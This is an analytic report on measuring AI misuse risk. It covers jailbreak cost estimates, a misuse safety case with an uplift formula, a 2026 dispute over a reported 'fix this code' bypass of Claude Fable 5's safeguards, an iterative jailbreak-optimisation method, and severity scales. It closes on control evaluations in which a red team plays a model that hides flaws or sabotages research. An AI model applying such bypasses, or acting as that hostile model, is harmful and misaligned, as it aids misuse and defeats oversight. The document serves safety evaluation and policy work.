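FAR.AI used the rule of three to calculate the $14,000 figure. Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations implies that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations are universal jailbreaks, at least as its graders measured them. Since there are more than 100 million combinations, that limit would still allow about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The dollar figure also depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, and would have been about a tenth as high if it had tested a tenth as many combinations. The figure can't be used to rank the two stronger models either,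 because FAR.AI gives the same limit, $14,200, for every model and domain in which it found nothing.

Timm and colleagues write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. This limit applies to the average cost over many attackers, so some would succeed for less. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker willing to spend $1,420 would succeed about 10% of the time.

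These limits apply only to the kind of attack the tester sampled. Testing a thousand random combinations puts no statistical limit on the success rate of an attack that an expert chooses or that someone adjusts after each refusal. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

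## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

A red team can measure how long it takes to get past a model's safeguards, but not how many attacks that delay will prevent. That number depends on how many people would try to cause harm, how long they would keep trying and what they could achieve without the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines these factors in one calculation. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Here, an imaginary developer has an AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm, measured for example in deaths per year.

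The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the paper, presents the method as one of several options. A developer might instead show that its model isn't capable enough to help cause the harm, or that society has become better at withstanding it.

### The novice and the red team

The opponent is a novice acting alone, with less than $30,000 and little or no relevant experience. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The novice is a bounded-rational opponent, who will give up when the work takes too long. The red team that stands in for the novice is a bounded adversary and is deliberately more capable. The developer hires contractors who are skilled at evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them should own shares in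 the company, because a shareholder might prefer not to find a problem that delays a release. Members of the public can also take part through a bounty programme. Everyone on the red team has at least a novice's resources, including money to buy jailbreaks on black markets.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the chosen route to harm. Red-teamers can word the requests however they like and start with the easiest, whereas real novices need answers in the order their project requires. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Each red-teamer's results form an evasion-cost curve, which shows how many requests the model had fulfilled after the red-teamer had spent a given amount of time evading safeguards. The developer can then compare that time with the time a novice is willing to spend.

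Account bans would interrupt the test, so the developer doesn't enforce them. It tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust this figure for illegal methods the team can't try.

The developer also has to adjust how often it patches jailbreaks during the test. After release, it retrains its filters against new jailbreaks every 24 hours. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get answers to the entire list of requests before the next patch, but a novice who can use only three answers a day would still need most of them when the patch arrived. During the test, the developer therefore also patches after every three fulfilled requests.

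### The uplift formula

The formula compares three situations, marked by subscripts: no assistant ("none"), an assistant without safeguards ("pre") and an assistant with them ("post"). The other symbols are:

- a: the expected number of attempts per year.
- D: the expected damage from one successful attempt.
- t: the time a novice invests in an attempt.
- T and f_T(t): T is that time treated as a random quantity, because novices differ. Its probability density, f_T(t), describes how common each value of t is.
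- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t): the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds in each situation.
- r: the number of requests a novice has fulfilled.
- Q: the number of requests per day that a novice would make to the unprotected model.
- E(r): the total time spent evading safeguards to fulfil r requests. It is also random, with density f_E,r.
- R: the expected harm per year in a given situation.
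- U: the uplift, meaning the expected harm per year that the safeguarded assistant adds.

The uplift is the difference between two risks:

U = R_post − R_none

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

Each integral runs over all t from zero upward and gives the average chance of success across everyone who tries. Multiplying by a and D converts this chance into expected harm per year. The paper's second equation has p_pre where it should have p_none. Anyone who copied it would subtract the risk of the unprotected model and conclude that releasing a safeguarded model prevents attacks.

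The remaining equation brings in the red team's results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a novice would make two requests a day to an unprotected model. They would finish 60 requests in 30 days and have some chance of success by then. If the safeguards delay them by 60 days, they reach the same point, with the same chance of success, after 90 days.

Experts on the threat estimate four of the seven inputs: a, D, T and p_none. They estimate p_pre and Q from tests of the model's dangerous capabilities, and only E from the red team's results.

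### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten novices a year make an attempt. Of these, 70% stop after 30 days, 25% after 90 and 5% after 300. Getting past the safeguards takes a novice 60 days at the start, after which they have a reusable jailbreak and lose no more time.

| Novice stops after | Attempts per year | Success without the model | Success with an unprotected model | Success with a safeguarded model |
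|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 90 days | 2.5 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 300 days | 0.5 | 10% | 30% | 27% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.075 | 0.54 | 0.185 |

The unprotected model adds 0.54 − 0.075 = 0.465 successes a year, and the safeguarded model adds 0.185 − 0.075 = 0.11. The safeguards therefore cut the added risk by about 76%, from about one extra success every two years to one every nine. If each success caused 1,000 deaths, the safeguarded model would add 110 expected deaths a year, which the developer would compare with its threshold.

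That percentage depends heavily on how persistent the novices are:

| Situation | Successes added by an unprotected model | Successes added by a safeguarded model | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix above | 0.465 | 0.11 | 76% |
| Everyone stops at 30 days | 0.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Everyone persists for 300 days | 2.0 | 1.7 | 15% |
| The mix above, with a universal jailbreak public | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0% |

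The red team would report a 60-day delay in each of the first three situations. A developer can't tell from this figure alone whether its safeguards prevent nearly all of the added harm or hardly any. Even in the original mix, the 5% of attempts that last 300 days account for 77% of the remaining added risk. The developer therefore most needs to know about the rarest and most persistent novices.

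*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model of open-weight releases that safeguards a determined person can remove may still be worthwhile if most opponents aren't determined. Such safeguards can deter opportunistic misuse, but they also slow down people who use the released models for defence. Whether they do more good than harm depends on how much misuse they deter and how much defensive work they delay.

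Novices also differ in how quickly they find a jailbreak. If half of them lost no time and the other half lost 120 days, the average delay would still be 60 days, but half of the people who stop at 30 days would now have full use of the model from the start. If 180 days with an unprotected model gave a 22% chance of success, the safeguarded model would add 0.25 successes a year instead of 0.11, and the safeguards would reduce the added successes by only 46%. A developer that put only the average delay into the formula could greatly underestimate the risk, so Clymer and colleagues keep a separate curve for each red-teamer and combine them into a distribution.

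### When the safeguards suddenly fail

Safeguards can get weaker after release, when many more people look for ways around them. The imaginary developer therefore keeps its red team working. It commits to strengthening the safeguards or restricting access to the assistant within one month of learning that the risk is heading above the threshold. Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary.

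To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulate a deployment in which novices start at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Risk doesn't jump to its new level at once, because novices still need time to carry out their plans. With the paper's example settings, risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so the developer has about two months to notice the problem and one to correct it.

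The simulation gives people credit for the progress they have already made. When the jailbreak appears, it finds the point on the unprotected model's success curve that matches a novice's current chance of success, and the novice continues from there at the faster pace. (The published pseudo-code appears to count the earlier progress twice, which would overstate the risk after the failure.)

Applying the same idea to the invented example gives a shorter delay. Novices who are still looking for a jailbreak when one becomes public can stop looking and start work. If each attempt succeeds or fails on the day the novice stops, the annual rate of added successes changes as follows:

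| Days since the jailbreak became public | Added successes per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 0.45 |
| 300 | 0.465 |

If the threshold is 0.3 added successes a year and the chance of success rises steadily between the values in the example, the risk exceeds the threshold after about 45 days. A developer that needs a month to respond therefore has roughly two weeks to notice the jailbreak. With a threshold of 0.2, the risk exceeds it after about 19 days, so a one-month response is too slow even if the developer notices immediately. The time available depends on how quickly novices can do harm and how far below the threshold the risk was at the start.

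Restricting access doesn't immediately return the risk to its old level, because novices can keep the answers they have saved and some may already have passed the hardest part of their project. A developer should therefore aim to act well before the simulated risk crosses the threshold.

The simulation assumes that a jailbroken assistant is as useful as one without safeguards. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) is consistent with this, although it cites earlier work in which the loss of ability ranged from almost nothing to over 90%, depending on the attack. Assuming no loss is a sensible way to avoid underestimating the danger. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt or when they start. This is less cautious, because news that a popular chatbot will now help with weapons could attract people who would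 never have looked for a jailbreak themselves.

### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but think developers can choose the inputs so that any errors overstate the risk. Their example relies on expert judgement as evidence that the assumptions are cautious enough, so it is important to know whether an error in each assumption would overstate or understate the risk.

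**Attempts are independent.** The expected number of successes doesn't depend on this assumption, because averages add up even when events are linked. But an average of 0.11 successes a year could mean one success every nine years or ten at once every ninety. Emergency services might cope with one attack but not ten, so the damage per success, D, might not be constant. Novices who share jailbreaks also change the average, because the second person doesn't have to repeat the first person's 60-day search. The simulation covers the extreme case in which everyone gets the jailbreak, but a small group might share one privately for months without the developer finding out.

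The claims that make up a safety case have a similar problem. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that high confidence in the overall conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim, and that simple ways of combining the claims often assume without good reason that they are independent. The misuse safety case has about ten supporting claims, including that the requests are representative and that the red team is more capable than the average novice. If each claim were 95% certain and they were independent, the chance that all ten were true would be only about 60%. If the same mistaken expert had approved several of them, those claims could easily all be false.

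**The estimate assumes that a novice spends only time.** A novice can also spend money, and buying a jailbreak may take an hour. The test therefore gives red-teamers a cash budget, and the developer buys jailbreaks from black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. A developer could also compare the novice's budget with the expected dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which is the measure that Timm and colleagues use.

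The effect of fear is harder to express in days. Someone warned that the company may report them to the police could give up at once, even if opening another account would take only an afternoon. The formula would then underestimate the value of the safeguards. The formula also uses the same distribution of effort with and without the assistant, although an assistant can encourage people to keep trying. Someone who would have quit after a month of failed experiments might continue for a year with an assistant patiently tutoring them.

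The formula also assumes that novices keep using the assistant however long the safeguards delay them. If evading the safeguards took 250 days, someone who invested 300 days would have only 50 days of useful work with the model, and might do worse than someone who had never tried it. The formula could then give a negative uplift, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the assistant prevents attacks. Real novices can go back to textbooks, so a developer should not let p_post fall below p_none.

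**The estimate assumes a fixed number of attempts.** If releasing the safeguarded model doubled the attempts in the invented example from 10 to 20, expected successes would rise to 0.37 a year, and the model would add 0.295 of them instead of 0.11. Comparing protected and unprotected models would barely reveal this increase, because the safeguards would still cut the added risk by 71% if the unprotected model attracted the same 20 attempts.

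*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models how AI could change both the number of people able to make a dangerous virus and the share of them who would try in a given year. It also estimates how likely an attack is to start an epidemic. In the scenario where AI gives good help with both laboratory work and planning, the share who would try doubles among people with a science degree and among the general public, but stays the same among people with a doctorate in laboratory biology. Together with the larger number of capable people, this raises the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, if nobody adds further protections.

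The safety case works best for harmful projects that take weeks and require repeated help. An attacker who needs one working piece of malicious code might get it from a single lucky jailbreak and use it the same day. A developer that takes a month to respond would act too late, and a red team that measured the time needed to fulfil a long list of requests would have measured the wrong thing. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. They also warn that some kinds of harm can be caused in so many ways that no list of requests will represent them all. They suggest testing a version of the harm that is especially easy, or especially close to legitimate work, because someone who can't get help with that probably can't get help with the rest.

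### Later models of misuse

Later researchers have mostly worked on the parts of the calculation that Clymer and colleagues leave to experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each, it estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. The best AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases. No single factor was the main cause of the change in risk across all the cases, which is a reason to doubt calculations that let AI affect only one factor.

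The estimates are tentative. Nine cybersecurity experts provided them for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts. In the one scenario where they could compare the two methods, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

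They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar multiplier. It calculates expected harm as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success, then scales the harm from AI according to how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's service counts as 1, restricted access as less than 1, and open weights possibly as more than 1.

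A single multiplier is simple but hides how much the effect of safeguards varies between attackers. In the invented example, the safeguards leave 24% of the added risk in place overall, but none of it for people who stop at 30 days, 11% for those who stop at 90 and 85% for those who stop at 300. A developer that applied the 24% to a different population, such as well-funded criminal gangs, could underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of three or four. It would be useful to combine the effort distribution of Clymer and colleagues with the changing number of attackers in these later models.

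The evidence for the multipliers is also poor. Anterola and colleagues chose their values for illustration and say that the evidence is weakest on how much different release conditions reduce harm. Even the amount of existing harm is uncertain. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. A model that increased cybercrime by 1% would add $5 billion of harm by the first figure and $166 million by the second, so the choice of figure could decide whether the model exceeds a $1 billion threshold.

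For biology, they conclude that there is too little evidence to set a numerical threshold. Righetti does estimate the annual risk, at 1.0%, but his 90% range runs from 0.15% to 13%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. The two studies agree that AI could multiply the risk several times, but a developer that has to prove the risk is below a fixed threshold also needs to know the level of risk.

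Regulators have not settled which method to use. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code doesn't define the term and that researchers don't agree on what it means. A developer can therefore choose a method that suits its case, and outsiders need to see the inputs to judge the result.

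### When caution cries wolf

If a developer chooses a pessimistic value for each uncertain input, the overestimates can multiply. Doubling five inputs that all multiply the risk would make the estimate 32 times too high, turning the 0.11 added successes a year in the invented example into about 3.5. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this cautious risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies unnecessarily. Staff who have seen several false alarms may also respond more slowly to a real one.

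An expert who raises every estimate of success to be cautious also raises the estimated chance of success without the model, which makes the model look less dangerous. If the expert estimates that people who persist for 300 days without the model succeed 20% of the time instead of 10%, the estimated number of successes the safeguarded model in the example adds each year falls from 0.11 to 0.06.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" and consider it more useful than no model. It is most useful when the conclusion stays the same across all plausible inputs. If the added risk is far below the threshold even when a fifth of novices persist for 300 days, the developer doesn't need to know the exact share. If the conclusion changes when that share rises from 5% to 8%, more weeks of red-teaming won't resolve the uncertainty, and the developer should report that the conclusion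 depends on the share.

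## Judging a reported jailbreak: the dispute over Claude Fable 5

Calculations like these take weeks of testing and expert judgement. In June 2026, the US government took less than a day to decide how dangerous one reported jailbreak was, and it reached a very different conclusion from Anthropic, the model's developer.

### Release, withdrawal and return

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, while Claude Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Because Fable 5 was built on the same model, only its safeguards kept the public from using those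 abilities.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past those safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then phoned at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

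At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive placing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. It barred all foreign nationals from using them, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) reports in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* that his script, which called Fable 5 about once a minute, stopped working at 9:59 p.m. The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

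### What the researchers asked for

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive. Anthropic gave her a copy to review, and she said the company wasn't paying her. In the account that Willison quotes, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

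Such a script is useful to both defenders and attackers. To check that a repair works, a programmer tries the attack it should stop, and the same attack may work on any computer without the repair. Anthropic confirmed that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

### Which opponent counts

The government said little in public about the technique. One administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had been overconfident and dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. On this view, the adversary to worry about is anyone who gets past a block, because that person can then use the most capable hacking model in the world.

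Amazon's own view is harder to establish. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Axios' sources said the report showed how to reach parts of Mythos that threatened national security, which would put Amazon's view close to the government's. Amazon later helped Anthropic review the evidence.

Anthropic cared about a different adversary, one who gains an ability they couldn't get elsewhere. It gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws Fable 5 had found, and every model tested could write the one demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. In its statement of 12 June, which Willison reproduces, Anthropic added that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass. A bounded-rational attacker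 would therefore have had no reason to use Fable 5.

Moussouris doubted that there had been a jailbreak. She argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that no developer could stop a model from answering such requests without making it worse at repairing code. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Her experience handling software flaws gives her opinion weight, but Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and the government's technical assessment is not public.

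Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence about the flaws in the report, but weaker evidence about the technique. If 20 flaws are all easy enough for Opus 4.8 to find, then Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 will both find all 20, and the result won't show whether the technique could get Fable 5 to find harder ones. A more informative test would check whether "fix this code" gets Fable 5 to reveal flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, which is a narrower claim than saying it never could.

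A harmless bypass can also help an attacker who keeps working on it. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains a method that the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. The attacker starts with harmful prompts that the model always refuses and randomly distorts their text until some versions get through. The attacker then adds text to the prompts and adjusts it to increase the share that gets through, while gradually removing the distortion, until the prompts read normally and still work. The method works because the attacker can learn from partial successes which changes help. A bypass that yields nothing dangerous might provide a similar starting point, so the government had some reason to worry about more than the answers in Amazon's report.

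### The safety margin

Anthropic's main defence against such attacks is a set of filters it calls classifiers. In July it published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers should tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems to test them, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
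| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, studying malware | Allow |

The blocked requests in the lower half of the table make up the safety margin. Anthropic knows that most of them are harmless but blocks them so that fewer dangerous requests get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

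Suppose a classifier rates how risky each request looks from 0 to 100, and only requests rated above 70 are dangerous. The developer blocks everything above 40. A rewording that lowers ratings by 20 points can get a request rated 50 through, which does little harm, but a dangerous request rated 75 only drops to 55 and is still blocked. If the developer had blocked only requests above 70, the same rewording would have let through dangerous requests rated up to 90.

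This protection works only if disguising a request changes its rating no more than moderately. A request to repair code may look innocent whether the flaw in the code is trivial or one that only a few experts could find. If so, the wording could lower a dangerous request's rating from 90 to 10, and a margin of 30 points would not help.

Anthropic uses the margin to sort jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets through a block but stays within the margin, or sometimes reaches ambiguous requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. On 30 June Anthropic placed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in the minor group. Eighteen days earlier it had called Amazon's technique "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which sounds more serious. Anthropic had not yet published its definitions at that point, however.

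Amazon's result only partly fits that group. Repairing known flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk, but writing exploits is in the high-risk category, which Fable 5 should always refuse. The one demonstration of an attack would count as high-risk by type of task alone, so Anthropic's case for calling the jailbreak minor depends on its comparison with weaker models.

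The meaning of "universal" is just as important. Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that in July FAR.AI found none among its 1,500 fixed combinations. But CNAS points out that, according to Fable 5's model card, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic's statement could still be true if that jailbreak covered too few kinds of harm to count as universal, or if Anthropic had fixed it before release.

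A wide margin also produces more reports of jailbreaks. In the example above, a developer that blocked only requests above 70 would have answered the request rated 50, so there would have been no bypass to report. If governments treat every bypass as a failure, developers can reduce their failures by blocking less. Measuring what an attacker gains avoids that incentive, but someone has to compare models for each reported bypass.

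### What the new classifier changed

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

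The 99% figure applies to one known attack. The retests by Nasr and colleagues showed that such a figure doesn't predict how well a defence will work against people who adapt to it.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may get much the same help. The adversary the government had in mind matters because they got past a block, and the new classifier was a large improvement against them. But an adversary who wanted only the answers in Amazon's report lost almost nothing. Against the adversary Anthropic had in mind, the change would matter only if the technique could also have reached flaws that weaker models miss, and Anthropic's comparison did not rule that out.

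Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) gives an example of overblocking, in which its author asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks and the classifiers sent the question to Opus 4.8. An answer from a weaker model is better than a refusal, but a defender with a difficult flaw to repair loses the stronger model when it would help most. Moussouris titled a later post "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders". Anthropic has since narrowed a different set of filters. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a change that makes the biology classifier block many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

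### A scale for severity

The two sides had no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Testers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
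|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts | Other available tools give the same help |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw, which scores 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try and takes little skill with AI models | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
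| Discoverability | The technique is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization refer to different kinds of expertise. Capability gain concerns hacking knowledge, and whether the answers help a professional hacker or only a beginner. Ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak that takes an experienced prompter three weeks but produces an attack on a bank's payment system is high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. A one-sentence prompt that gets a textbook example of a database attack is low on capability gain and high on ease of weaponization.

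Unreliable answers reduce capability gain. If a jailbroken model reports 50 flaws and only two are real, the user may need an expert to pick them out, when the model was supposed to replace that expert. Skill at jailbreaking doesn't help the user tell which flaws are real.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or famous it is. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would be rated CJS-0. The government could accept the scale but reject this score by arguing that testers should measure the gain on the hardest flaws the technique could reveal. Under the draft, testers measure how far a successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, but this doesn't determine how widely they must search before concluding that the gain is zero.

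Adding the four scores makes sense if each point multiplies the expected harm by about the same factor. Call that factor k, and the scores g, b, w and d:

expected harm = constant × k^(g + b + w + d)

This also assumes that a point on one axis matters as much as a point on another. A secret, difficult technique that greatly helps experts with one flaw could score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0, and might let attackers into millions of computers. A trick that is slightly useful, slightly general, fairly hard to apply and fairly obscure could get the same total, with 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. Anthropic partly allows for this by letting assessors raise, but not lower, the level set by the total. They can do so if the jailbreak reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if it is more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks.

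Some scores can also change quickly. A jailbreak reported in confidence scores 0 for discoverability, but it gets the full score if somebody else posts it online the next day. A single rating at the time of the report could be out of date before the developer has fixed anything.

### How Log4Shell loses its score

Capability gain can change even if the jailbreak and the model stay the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used Java software that records what a program does. An attacker could take control of a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021.

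In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell at a time when no other tool or model can, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, every scanner already detects it, so the gain and the rating are both zero. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, notes that the model behaves the same way in both cases and that only the available alternatives differ.

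A severity score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the testers compared, just as a jailbreak test needs the date and the attacking model. Anthropic's filters also have to change as the available tools change. A request to find a flaw that no other widely available model can find is high-risk and blocked, but the same request becomes low-risk after a rival releases a model that can find it.

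The moving baseline is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But it can hide an increase in total danger, unlike OpenAI's fixed comparison with the tools of 2021. Once one poorly protected model can write a new kind of attack, a jailbreak that gets the same attack from a better-protected model scores zero.

### Who should give the score

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support a shared scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and says that even with his contacts, companies dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for repairs. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak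 to xAI in October 2025, with evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

They want developers to publish their scoring rules, let an independent expert hear appeals, and report how often managers overrule that expert. In the longer term, they also want an outside organisation to receive jailbreaks, score them, and notify every affected company. Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports. Anthropic's separate programme for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons still forbids participants to disclose them without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed them.

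Experience in software security shows the risk of relying on any single score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and was a model for Anthropic's scale. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random, partly because the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is using the flaw. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS. A jailbreak score similarly doesn't reflect where a technique is used, and the same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot. Resilient Cyber's author also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies it rates, and would prefer that OWASP, a non-profit, take on the work. The author is a founding member of OWASP's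 existing project to score AI flaws.

So far, the industry still controls the scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a CVSS-style rating. It covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. Sharing a scale makes it harder for one company to define categories in its own favor, but every company still benefits when jailbreaks of its models score low.

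CNAS proposes that the government judge reported jailbreaks. Its scale also has four axes: how many kinds of request a jailbreak unlocks, how dangerous the answers are, how many people can obtain it, and whether it works only in a single exchange or also in long agent tasks. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for task length, although a jailbreak that fails after one reply is of little use to someone who needs an agent to work for hours. Under the CNAS proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations on it, and run it against other companies' models before officials chose a response. In June, the variations could have included asking Fable 5 to fix harder flaws.

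## When the AI model itself may be the opponent

In the dispute over Fable 5, both sides worried about what a person could get the model to do. A control evaluation instead tests whether safeguards would hold if the AI model itself were trying to cause harm, for example by hiding a flaw in its developer's code or spoiling the results of safety research. The safeguards may include a second model that checks the first one's work, people who approve changes, and limits on which systems the model can reach. A red team plays the hostile model, either by choosing its actions directly or by instructing or training a copy of the model to misbehave. The result is an estimate of how often a harmful action would get past the safeguards.

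In the adversary model for such a test, the tester assumes that the AI would cause as much harm as it could, but has only the abilities that other tests have shown. Calling the AI "hostile" means only that it acts to cause harm and hides this where it can, and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

The argument for testing in this way has three premises:

1. Nobody can verify a model's intentions well enough to rely on them.
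2. Safeguards that hold against a hostile model also hold against a well-meaning one.
3. Testers can measure a model's ability, or at least put an upper limit on it.

If all three are true, a developer does not need to determine what a model is trying to do before showing that it is safe to use.

### What each assumption allows a developer to conclude

| Assumption about the model | Suitable test | What a good result permits | What it leaves open |
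|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning and competent | Tests of misuse by people | The developer can concentrate on dishonest users and unclear instructions | Anything the model does wrong unprompted |
| Well-meaning but error-prone | A large sample of realistic tasks | An estimate of how often accidents happen in similar work | Very rare accidents, and harm that the model hides |
| Hostile with limited ability | A control evaluation | With these safeguards, a model of this ability would probably fail even if it tried | Whether the deployed model is more able than its stand-in |
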